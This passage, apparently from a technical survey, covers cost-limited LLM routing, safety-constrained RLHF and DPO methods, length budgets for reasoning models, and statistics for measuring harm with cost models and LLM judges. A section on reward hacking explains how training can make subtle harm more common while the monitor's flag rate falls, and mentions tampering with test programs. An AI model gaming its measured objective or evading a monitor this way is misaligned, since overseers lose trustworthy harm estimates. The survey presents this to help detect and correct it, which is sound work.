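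A hard budget can also leave too little for the end of a single task. Atalar, Zhang and Joe-Wong (2025), in *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks*, consider tasks in which one model's output becomes the next model's input, such as summarising a medical record, checking the summary and making a diagnosis. If the router underestimates the cost of the early steps, the diagnosis may have to come from the cheapest model. To avoid this, they use a fixed weight on cost for each step, but this does not enforce a spending limit.

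### Several shared budgets and changing models

An operator who can't accept even one reply's worth of overspending has to reserve money before the reply starts. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, do this for several budgets at once, such as computing power and waiting time. Suppose 3 cents are left and a reply usually costs 1 cent but can cost 5. Qin and colleagues' rule would allow the reply to start. Lee and Wong's router would not, because it requires the full 5 cents to fit within the remaining budget. It then looks for a cheaper model or falls back on something that uses none of the budget, such as a stored answer or no answer.

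Each budget has its own adjustable penalty. Unlike ParetoBandit, the router uses a low estimate of each model's quality and a high estimate of its cost, based on how uncertain it is about each. This caution alone could stop the router from ever trying a new model. To prevent this, Lee and Wong audit a random share of requests by having all models answer and showing the router every result. The router estimates quality and cost only from audits among the most recent *W* requests.

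The hard limit holds in every run, provided that the reserved amount really covers the most a reply can cost. Lee and Wong also bound the regret over T requests. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

W + T × √( s / (ρW) ) + W × V + √T

where *s* is the number of context features that matter, ρ is the share of audited requests and V is the total amount of change in the models over time. A longer window gives the router more data, but it also takes longer for outdated results to drop out. The comparison is with a policy that knows the current models but has to keep to the average rate of spending on every request. A policy that could save money for a busier or more valuable period might do better.

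The only experiment was a simulation with 4,800 requests, four models and two abrupt changes. A router that learned from only the latest 700 requests earned 97.6% of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge of the models. A router that kept all its data also earned 97.6%, and one that stopped learning after the first 400 requests earned 96.9%. Discarding old data therefore made almost no difference, even though it is meant to help with changes like these.

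Two simplifications make the result look better than a real service could expect. When the simulated router checked whether a reply would fit the budget, it used the reply's actual cost, which a real router can't know in advance. The budget also excludes audits, which covered 28% of requests after the warm start. The four models together used about 1.45 units of computing power per audited request. After subtracting the reply the customer would have received anyway, audits add roughly 0.32 units per request, averaged over all requests, which is about as much as the whole budget of 0.31 for serving customers.

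### Limiting poor replies and minimising cost

Some operators would rather fix the quality of the service and spend as little as possible. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, let the operator require, for example, that at least 80% of 1,000 replies satisfy the user, with a probability of at least 95%. For T replies, with Y = 1 for a satisfactory reply and 0 for any other, the limit is

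P( Y₁ + … + Y_T ≥ (1 − ε) × T ) ≥ 1 − δ

with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 in this case. The router sends each request to the model with the lowest value of

cost − λ × optimistic chance of satisfying the user

and then updates λ to

max(0, λ + η × (1 − ε + margin − Y))

λ is the weight of the penalty for falling short of the target. Without the margin, one unsatisfactory reply raises λ by as much as four satisfactory replies lower it.

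The margin is needed because the number of satisfactory replies varies by chance. If every reply has exactly an 80% chance of satisfying the user, nearly half of all runs with 1,000 replies will have fewer than 800 satisfactory ones. For 95% of runs to reach 800, the average chance has to be about 82%.

The router also needs a fallback model whose chance of satisfying the user is known and above the target. Anjarlekar and colleagues prove that the limit then holds for long enough streams, while the extra cost of learning grows like √T and is higher when the fallback's quality is closer to the target. Long enough can mean thousands of requests. In their formula, the margin added to the target for 1,000 requests is 47 percentage points, which would raise an 80% target to an impossible 127%. With a fallback that satisfies 95% of users, the stream needs nearly 10,000 requests before the fallback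 alone could reach the raised target.

In simulations with 1,000 requests, the router met the 80% target in almost every trial. Without the margin, or without the updates to λ, it almost never did. A version that limited only the expected share of satisfied users failed too. The test with real language models used only 100 queries and five models, and a formula generated the users' satisfaction from an AI judge's scores.

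The limit covers the whole stream, so a router that has satisfied its first 800 users could disappoint the last 200 and still meet it. The router also never revises its figure for the fallback model's quality, regardless of user feedback. If the supplier makes that model worse, complaints will raise λ, and the router may then send it even more requests.

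## Training a text generator under safety and length limits

A router chooses between language models but does not change them. If every available model writes harmful or needlessly long replies, the operator has to fine-tune one, meaning train it further. The model then writes better replies without the slow search that InferenceGuard runs for every reply.

### Text generation as a CMDP

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the usual reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token. An episode is one reply, which ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the maximum length.

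Each new state is the old text plus one token, so the learner doesn't have to estimate which state comes next. But there are far too many states to count visits to each one. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are already 2.5 billion possible replies of two tokens.

Reward and cost are usually scored once each, after the reply is finished, so the designer can also treat the whole reply as a single action, as in the running example. Both descriptions give the same average reward and cost. Treating each token as an action helps with training, because an extra network can predict the final cost from unfinished text, which helps identify the tokens that made a harmful reply more likely.

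The starting states are the prompts, so a limit on average cost refers to the mix of prompts used in training.

### Learning reward and cost from comparisons

A program can count tokens, but helpfulness and harm need a judge. People find it easier to compare two replies than to give each a number, so developers train a reward model on comparisons. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a judge prefers reply A to reply B with probability

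P(A over B) = σ( R(A) − R(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the probability is 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities. That does no harm to a reward, but it makes a limit such as "cost at most 0" meaningless, because zero could be anywhere. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, fix the zero point by also asking judges whether each reply is safe. They imagine a reply exactly on the boundary, with a cost of 0, and treat the label "harmful" as a judgement that a reply is worse than this one. For each pair, the training loss of the cost model is

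−ln σ( C(worse) − C(better) ) − ln σ( s₁ × C(worse) ) − ln σ( s₂ × C(better) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the labels of the worse and the better reply, +1 for harmful and −1 for safe. A reply with a cost of −2 then has an 88% chance of the label "safe".

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five replies to one prompt have five labels but ten possible comparisons, and 20 replies have 190. Even if all the replies are safe, the comparisons raise the cost score of the least safe one, and in a constructed example with five replies they raise it above zero, which marks it as unsafe. The researchers therefore train their cost model on the labels alone, with scores between 0 and 1. The model's classifications matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time. They define harm broadly, labelling anything that could help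 with wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

Training usually includes one more term, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. The full problem is to

maximise E[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C] ≤ d

where KL is the divergence that CPO uses to measure its steps and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from drifting far away and from exploiting errors in the reward model. At a price λ on cost, the best policy gives reply *y* to prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

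π_ref(y|x) × exp( (R(x, y) − λ C(x, y)) / β )

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time. If a harmful reply scores 0.5 points less than a harmless one after the cost penalty, and β is 0.1, its probability falls to about 0.07%. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, so a rule that forbids every harmful reply can't hold exactly if the reference model can write one.

### Safe RLHF step by step

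Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method of fine-tuning on human comparisons. Dai and colleagues believe they were the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. They separate reward from cost because a judge who has to name one overall winner must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different judges will decide differently. For example, if someone asks how to commit a serious crime, a detailed answer is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal.

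One round of Safe RLHF has four steps:

1. Collect prompts and let the current model write replies.
2. Have judges label each question and answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Then have them rank pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. Train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
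4. Fine-tune the language model with PPO on reward minus price times cost, and adjust the price as the average cost changes.

Dai and colleagues wanted every possible reply to have a cost of at most 0. Because this is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, they limit the average cost instead, and they add a constant to that average to make the limit stricter or looser.

The researchers ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that gave both harmless and harmful replies to the same prompts. Most of the safety-related prompts soon stopped producing harmful replies, so from the second round on, the researchers attacked the model, which is known as red-teaming, and added the prompts that had worked. Because this changed the set of prompts and made it harder each time, an average cost of −1 in one round doesn't mean the same as −1 in the next.

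Human judges found the model more helpful and less harmful after the three rounds. The method also balanced these two goals better than training with a fixed weight on cost. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of such judgements, reports the same two improvements on Alpaca-7B, but measures them with reward and cost models. The human judgements are stronger evidence, because a policy can learn to score low on a cost model without becoming harmless.

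How the price moves also matters. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, updates the logarithm of the price:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × excess cost

The excess is a moving average, and α is a step size. The penalty weight can never become negative, but it changes very slowly when it is low. With α = 0.1 and a constant excess of 2, the weight takes about 46 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, then three more to pass 2. Starting with a low weight therefore leads to a long period of harmful replies followed by a sudden correction.

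### Training without separate scoring models

Safe RLHF trains three models: one for reward, one for cost and the language model itself. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes a separate reward model unnecessary. It turns round the formula for the best policy. Without a limit, two replies to the same prompt differ in reward by

R(A) − R(B) = β × [ ln( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − ln( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) ]

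DPO puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly until the recorded choices are as likely as possible.

A limit complicates this, because the language model should now follow reward minus price times cost, and nobody has compared replies by that measure. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, get round this in two stages. They use ordinary DPO to train a model on the helpfulness comparisons, which gives them the reward difference for any pair of replies. The cost difference then follows from the probabilities of the model that they are looking for:

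C(A) − C(B) = (1/λ) × [ R(A) − R(B) − β × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B) ]

where the log-ratio of a reply is ln(π / π_ref). They fit this expression to the harmlessness comparisons.

Suppose A is a detailed dangerous answer, B is a refusal and β is 0.1. Under the helpfulness model, A's log-ratio is 10 higher than B's, so A's reward is 1 higher. If A's safety cost is 2 higher than B's and the weight on cost is 1, A's combined score is 1 lower. The final model should therefore give A a log-ratio 10 lower than B's, so that it favors the refusal as strongly as the helpfulness model favors the dangerous answer.

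This takes two trained models instead of three, which saves memory. Du and colleagues also bound how much reward the final model loses and how far it can exceed the limit. In their tests the method did about as well as the best competitor, which has no such guarantee.

SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues (2025), trains only one model. As Du and colleagues describe it, when the preferred reply in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps the two, then runs DPO on the corrected data. SafeDPO did clearly worse than Du and colleagues' own method in the same tests.

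Recorded comparisons may not include any replies like those a new model will write. Du and colleagues therefore add an online version, which collects new comparisons and gives unfamiliar replies a bonus, an ordinary form of optimism. Its guarantees no longer depend on what the old data covered. But the harm of unfamiliar replies is also the least certain, so the bonus is better suited to a laboratory than to a service with users.

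### Stronger guarantees for the final model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. The method proposed there, HC-RLHF, aims at

P( average cost of the trained model ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability allows for the chance that the data are unrepresentative. For example, if a finished model is tested on 1,000 new prompts and the costs have a standard deviation of 2, the measured average must be about 0.10 below the limit for 95% confidence. With only 100 prompts, it must be about 0.33 below. The quantity inside the probability is still an average, and it still depends on the cost model being right. Chittepu and colleagues report that a later method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs.

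Pandit and colleagues drop the adjustable price and maximise

E[R] − λ × max( 0, E[C] − d )

with a fixed λ. Earlier, no fixed weight on cost could single out the best mixture in the running example. This penalty can, because it applies only above the limit. Up to one third of long replies, each extra long reply raises quality at no charge. Beyond that, the charge outweighs the gain for any λ above 0.0667. The designer only has to choose a weight that is high enough.

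Pandit and colleagues bound the excess by comparing the best policy under the penalty with the best permitted one. The best policy under the penalty can exceed the limit only if the extra reward is at least as large as the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the excess is therefore at most R_max / λ. (Their theorem also allows negative rewards. Two policies' rewards can then differ by 2 × R_max, so the penalty has to be twice as large.) With R_max = 1 and a tolerated excess of 0.01, λ has to be 100, some 1,500 times what the running example needs.

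In practice they use a moderate λ without checking it against R_max, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which nobody can verify for a large network. Human judges preferred their model to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new cost model may have contributed as much to this result as the penalty did.

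The adjustable price may also give a good average over many policies but a poor last one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that developers release the last model. In the simplest problem of this type, updating the policy and the price simultaneously with a step size of 0.1 increases the distance from the solution by 0.5% per update, which compounds to 64% after 100 updates.

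The remedy is to look one step ahead. The learner first computes a provisional policy from the previous penalty for breaking the limits, and a provisional penalty from the previous policy's results. It then updates the actual policy using the provisional penalty, and the actual penalty using the provisional policy. This damps the swings because each update takes into account where the other is heading.

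Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the best permitted one if the learner can set the probability of every reply freely. With a neural network, the last policy only gets close, and the remaining gap depends on how well the network can represent the best policy and on estimation errors. The proof assumes slack, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every reply some minimum probability, which is tiny when there are billions of possible replies.

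### When an average hides a badly served group

Suppose 90% of prompts are everyday questions, with an average cost of −2, and 10% are medical questions, with an average cost of 10. The overall average is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8, which is within a limit of 0, but the replies to medical questions are still harmful on average. Training doesn't correct this, because the penalty weight falls while the overall average is below the limit. If more than one in six prompts were medical questions, the model would exceed the limit even if its replies stayed the same.

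Safe replies can offset harmful ones more easily when the limit is on harm scores than when it is on money, because spending can't fall below zero but a harm score can be as low as −10. One reply at −10 makes up for two at 5. Pandit and colleagues' scale runs from 0 to 1, so with a limit of 0.1 on the average score, it takes nine perfectly safe replies to offset one that scores 1.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the effect safety compensation and show it in practice. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

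Their method, RePO, replaces each reply's cost C with max(0, C) before taking the average. In the example, the everyday questions then count as 0 and the medical ones as 10, for an average of 1. In each batch, safe replies train the model on reward alone, while unsafe replies train it on

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

The number of unsafe replies fell both for the model that already met the average limit and for one that didn't.

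Pandit and colleagues also set the penalty to zero below the limit, but they average the costs first, so their penalty would be zero in the medical example. They argue that limiting the cost of every reply leads to brittle training aimed at the worst case. This objection applies more to a literal ban on exceeding the limit than to RePO, which averages the excesses, so one extreme reply counts for only a small part of the batch.

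RePO has a different problem because its average excess can't be below zero, so no policy meets the limit with room to spare. Without that slack, the earlier bound on the penalty weight no longer applies, and the ordinary update can only raise the weight. Since the reference model also occasionally writes something harmful, training has to stop at some finite weight with some harm left. Peng and colleagues therefore speak of safety on nearly all prompts.

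### LACONIC: a limit on length

Models that reason step by step often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the operator pays for each one. LACONIC limits the average response length to B tokens. Limiting the average leaves the model room to write more for a hard mathematics problem than for simple arithmetic.

The obvious cost, (L − B) / B for a reply of L tokens and a budget of B, rewards the model for shortening replies that are already within the budget whenever the cost's weight is above zero. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a small mathematics model, accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and the average reply shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. Training later recovered, and the final model was almost as accurate and as brief as the one that LACONIC produced, so the final scores alone do not show the collapse during training.

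LACONIC uses a clipped cost instead:

cost = max( 0, (L − B) / B )

The model's score for a reply is the task reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ times this cost. After each batch with average length L̄, the price becomes

new λ = λ + η × ( L̄ / B − 1 ), kept between 0 and Λ

The price still depends on the plain average, so short replies can bring it down.

The cap Λ prevents a bad incentive. With B = 2,000 and a price of 1.5, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens would score 1 − 1.5 × 1 = −0.5, less than the 0 for a short wrong answer. To rule this out for every length up to a maximum of L_max, Liu and colleagues set

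Λ = B / (L_max − B)

which is 1 for B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000. At that price, the longest correct answer scores exactly 0.

The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several replies to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. When all the replies in a group are correct, this division makes the pressure to be brief the same for any weight on the length cost above zero. Suppose four replies are correct, two with 1,500 tokens and two with 3,000. With a weight of 0.4, they score 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, which become +1, +1, −1 and −1 after the division. A weight of 0.04 gives the same result. This may partly explain why the unclipped cost did so much damage. With clipping, the pressure at least stops once all replies are within the budget.

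Clipping can also lower the reward. The best policy under the average limit might use 1,000 tokens on easy questions and 3,000 on hard ones, but LACONIC penalises the long replies and doesn't let the short ones offset them. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the resulting loss of reward is at most B / L_max. With the numbers above, that bound is 0.5, half the maximum reward, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

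### What happens outside the training conditions

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. During training, they set B = 2,000 and cut off every reply at about 4,000 tokens. They tested the model on four other sets of problems, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per reply. The table gives averages over the four sets.

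| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.06 | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length cost | 48.40 | 3,484 |
| Fixed penalty on length (Efficient-Reasoning) | 47.19 | 3,277 |
| Maximum length as part of the reward (L1-Max) | 45.42 | 2,231 |
| Cut-off lowered in stages (ThinkPrune) | 49.71 | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.28 | 2,462 |

LACONIC halved the length of replies and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Ordinary training with the same cut-off, the control in the second row, already shortened replies by a third, so the length cost does not account for the whole reduction.

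Accuracy also changed more on some test sets than the small average loss suggests. It fell by 4 points on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, and by 3 on OlympiadBench, but rose by 4 on Minerva. An operator whose users mostly ask hard questions would see a larger loss than the average.

The tested length of 2,462 tokens is 23% above the budget, even though the average length in training stayed close to it. The same thing happened with every budget that Liu and colleagues tried:

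| Budget B | Tested length | Excess | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64% | 47.05 |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41% | 48.33 |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38% | 49.11 |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23% | 50.28 |

One cause is the mix of questions. With B = 2,000, replies averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and 3,976 on AIME. The table weights each set equally, and a different mix would change the average for the same model.

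The cut-off is another likely cause, because training doesn't measure how long the truncated replies would have been. Suppose nine in ten replies take 1,500 tokens and the tenth would take 10,000. With a cut-off at 4,000, the training average is 1,750 tokens, and the length penalty falls because the model seems to be within its budget. With a cut-off at 32,000, the same model averages 2,350.

An operator who needs an average of 2,000 tokens on problems like these should therefore train with a lower budget, between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens by the figures above, and accept an accuracy of 47% or 48%. Alternatively, the operator can keep the training cut-off in service, which also caps the length of each reply but leaves some questions unanswered.

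On three sets of general knowledge and reasoning questions outside mathematics, LACONIC's replies were 44% shorter than those of ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was 31.7%, compared with 32.3% for GRPO. This suggests that LACONIC's brevity carries over to other subjects, though Liu and colleagues leave dialogue, summarising and programming to future work.

### Fixed penalties, accuracy floors and tightening budgets

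To test whether adjusting the penalty during training matters, Liu and colleagues trained the same model with fixed penalties and a budget of 1,000 tokens. A penalty of 0.001 gave replies of 3,396 tokens, hardly shorter than with no penalty. A penalty of 0.05 shortened them to 1,528 tokens, but accuracy fell to 41.5%. The adjustable penalty gave 1,643 tokens at 47.1% accuracy. Changing its step size tenfold made little difference, so the method does not simply replace one sensitive setting with another. However, they tried only three fixed penalties, and a better one may lie between 0.01 and 0.05.

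Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, turn the problem round. Their method, PALU, minimises length while the share of correct answers stays above a floor. Each question has its own token budget, at which the system cuts off the reply. After each pass through the data, PALU applies a simple rule:

- if at least 80% of the last answers to the question were correct, lower its budget by the gap between the longest correct answer and a typical one;
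- otherwise, put the budget back to the maximum of about 16,000 tokens.

Suppose a question has a budget of 3,000 tokens, the longest correct answer used all of it, and the median correct answer used 1,500. The new budget is 1,500. If the model's replies stayed the same length, about half of its correct answers would no longer fit, the share of correct answers would fall below the floor, and the budget would jump back to 16,000. The rule works only if training shortens the replies before that happens. It replaces the gradual penalty with two extremes, which saves tuning but risks large swings. Gao and colleagues tested one condition for avoiding these swings, that correct answers to the same question vary widely in length, and found that the longest were typically two to three times as long as the shortest.

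On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, PALU cut reply length by 65% and raised accuracy by 15%, averaged over five test sets. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, LACONIC cut the same model's reply length by 71% and lost 2 percentage points of accuracy. The comparison isn't fair, because the test sets differ and PALU started with a limit of 16,000 tokens per reply, while LACONIC never allowed more than about 4,000. Long replies in training may have helped PALU's model learn more mathematics.

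The choice between PALU and LACONIC depends on whether the operator has promised a level of accuracy or a level of cost. PALU protects accuracy but lets the cost rise if questions become harder, while LACONIC aims for a target cost and lets accuracy fall.

Some services need a strict length limit on every reply, for example because the model runs on a small device. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) reward the model only if its answer is correct and within the limit. A model that needs at least 80 tokens would never earn a reward under a limit of 50, so it would have nothing to learn from. They therefore start with a looser limit, the smallest at which the model already succeeds often enough, and tighten it as the model improves. In one example, the answer to a question about a 30% discount shrank from several sentences to little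 more than "100*.7=70".

### Which limits hold during training

None of these methods keeps harm within a limit from the first update, unlike S-OPS and OptPess-LP in small problems. Some place no limit on what the model writes while it learns.

| Method | What it limits | While training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average harm | Corrects after an excess | No formal guarantee |
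| Primal-dual DPO | Average harm | No limit on individual replies | Bounded excess |
| HC-RLHF | Average harm | Not covered by the guarantee | Within the limit with high confidence |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Average harm | Fixed penalty above the limit | Bounded excess if the penalty is large enough |
| RePO | Harm of each reply | Penalises each unsafe reply | Aims at nearly all replies |
| LACONIC | Average length | Steers the average, cuts off every reply | Aims at the budget, exceeded it in tests |
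| PALU | Accuracy on each question | Cuts off every reply at a changing budget | No fixed length |
| Tightening budgets | Length of each reply | Loosens the limit on purpose | Aims at the strict budget |

Exceeding the harm limit during training matters less for a text generator than for a robot, as long as the replies go to scoring models and not to users. The judges who label replies still have to read the harmful ones. Exceeding the token limit does matter during training, because the developer pays for those tokens too. Only a cut-off on reply length firmly limits how many are used. A batch of 1,000 replies with a cut-off of 4,000 tokens each can't use more than 4 million tokens, whatever the penalty on length.

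## Measuring cost and testing whether the limit was kept

The methods above all limit the measured cost, and when that cost represents harm, the measurement is only an estimate. Every form of limit that Wachi and colleagues compare takes the cost function, or the set of unsafe states, as given. If that function or set is wrong, a learner can meet the limit and still do more harm than the operator allows.

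Measured cost differs from true cost partly because of sampling error, where one batch of replies happens to be better or worse than usual. A larger batch reduces sampling error but not cost-model error, because a model that passes a certain kind of harmful reply will keep passing it however many replies are sampled.

Some harm is also recorded late or never. Suppose a faulty update causes 100 harmful replies a day, users report 30% of them, and each report takes ten days to arrive. The operator gets the first report after about 1,000 harmful replies have gone out. If the learner records zero cost until a report arrives, it trains on those replies as if they were harmless.

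The last problem is that training changes the replies, so the policy can move towards harmful ones that the cost model misses, as with the learned filters described earlier.

### How harm can double while the flag rate falls

Suppose 1% of replies are harmful. The cost model detects 80% of these and also flags 2% of harmless replies by mistake. In total it flags

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.78%

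of replies. After more training, 2% of replies are harmful, but in forms that the model detects only 40% of the time. It now flags

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 2.76%

Harm has doubled, and the monitor shows a slight improvement.

The cost model doesn't have to get worse for this to happen. Suppose it always detects 90% of blunt harmful replies and 10% of subtle ones:

| Share of all replies | Before | After |
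|---|---|---|
| Blunt and harmful | 0.875% | 0.75% |
| Subtle and harmful | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| Harmful in total | 1% | 2% |
| Flagged | 2.78% | 2.76% |

Training has made blunt harm rarer, as intended, but it has also made subtle harm ten times as common. A penalty weight that depends on the flag rate would not rise in response.

Reviewing only the flagged replies wouldn't reveal the change either, since about 29% of flags are correct both before and after it. The missed harm is among the unflagged replies, where reviewers would find about 2 harmful replies in a random 1,000 before the change and about 12 after it.

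This is a case of reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The term also covers quite different behaviours, such as tampering with the program that runs a test, and the survey warns against combining these different behaviours into one rate.

### Correcting the flag rate with a human-checked sample

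If people check some of the replies, the operator can estimate how often the cost model is wrong and correct for it. The formula comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978:

harm rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first situation this gives (2.78 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 1%, which is correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language models that judge other models' replies. They also work out how uncertain the result is. Write θ for the harm rate and *p* for the flag rate among *n* scored replies. People have checked m₀ harmless replies, which give the false-alarm rate *f*, and m₁ harmful ones, which give the detection rate *q*. The variance of the corrected estimate is about

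[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × q(1 − q)/m₁ ] / (q − f)²

With 100,000 scored replies, 1,000 checked harmless ones and 100 checked harmful ones, the estimated harm rate is 1% plus or minus about 1.1 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, and a small error in the false-alarm rate can exceed the harm rate.

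Having people check 1,100 random replies, without the cost model, would give an estimate of 1% plus or minus 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge generally has the greatest advantage over human checking when the true rate is near 50%, so human checks of random replies are hard to replace when harm is rare. On one benchmark of human preferences, none of the seven judges they examined gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone.

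### Why the sample has to be renewed

Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when the share of harmful replies changes, for instance because the mix of users has changed, provided that the judge's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. It doesn't help when the policy has moved towards replies that the judge misses, because the detection rate has then fallen. With the old rates, the corrected harm rate after the change is (2.76 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 0.97%. It takes a fresh sample to find that detection has dropped to 40%, which gives the true rate of (2.76 − 2) / (40 − 2) = 2%.

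The error can be much larger than that. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. When Fiedler corrected the marks using one checked sample for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points worse under one judge and 22 points worse under the other, with both 95% intervals entirely on the wrong side of zero. The uncorrected marks were less wrong, putting Gemma about 12 points behind.

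An operator who evaluates an updated policy using the old checked sample also assumes that the judge errs equally often on the old and updated policies. Fiedler suggests using Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, as a warning sign. In the harm example, J falls from 0.78 to 0.38. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. But the shared correction can mislead even when J is stable. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and their J values did not differ clearly, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with apparent confidence.

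A safer method, called PPI++, starts from a fresh human-checked sample of the current model's replies:

estimate = harm rate in the sample + *w* × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose people find 20 harmful replies in a random sample of 1,000, and the cost model flags 3.1% of that sample but 2.76% of all replies. The sample probably contains slightly more harm than the full set, so with *w* = 0.28 the estimate drops from 2% to 1.9%. The best *w* is smaller when the cost model is worse, and with a useless model the estimate is just the human count. In Fiedler's biology test, this method got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 14 points.

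### How many replies a test needs

If the true harm rate is θ, the chance of finding no harmful reply among *n* independent ones is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when θ is about 3/n. A clean sample of *n* therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 3/n. If the sample isn't clean, the operator needs a larger one:

| Harmful replies found | Upper bound on the rate | Sample to support 1% | Sample to support 0.1% |
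|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

The operator has to fix the sample size in advance. Taking more replies because one of the first 300 was harmful makes it a different test.

Small tests also reject good policies. A policy with a harm rate of 0.5%, half of a 1% limit, would pass a test requiring 300 harmless replies only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a harm rate of about 0.035%.

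These figures assume that the checkers recognise every harmful reply. If people review only the replies that the cost model flags, and the model detects 40% of harmful replies, then 300 replies with no confirmed harm support a limit of 2.5%, not 1%. The figures also assume independent samples, which ten replies from one conversation are not. Prompts from last year's test set may not resemble what users ask now.

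### Checking more than once

A 95% test passes a policy just over the limit up to 5% of the time. If the operator keeps drawing new samples until one of them passes, the chance of a wrong pass within 20 attempts is up to 64%. Monitoring a live service means checking all the time, so it needs bounds that hold at every check together. Statisticians call these a confidence sequence. If Uₙ is the upper bound after *n* replies, the requirement is

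P( true rate ≤ Uₙ for every n ) ≥ 95%

One way to build such bounds is to keep a running score. To test whether the harm rate is below 1%, start the score at 1. Multiply it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, after each harmless reply, and by 0.2 after each harmful one. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1

and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. So the score can't be expected to grow unless the policy is within the limit. By a classical result, Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The operator can look after every reply and declare the limit met as soon as the score gets there.

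That takes 373 harmless replies in a row, compared with 300 for a test that checks the data only once, and each harmful reply adds about 200 to the number needed. Repeating the calculation for every other possible rate shows which rates the data have ruled out so far. Uₙ is the highest rate not ruled out.

The calculation assumes one fixed policy. After an update, the score must restart at 1, or the old policy's good record would count in favour of the new one. To keep the total risk at 5% over any number of updates, the operator can allow 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second, halving the allowance each time. The tenth update then needs about 1,230 clean replies.

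### Testing an update before using it

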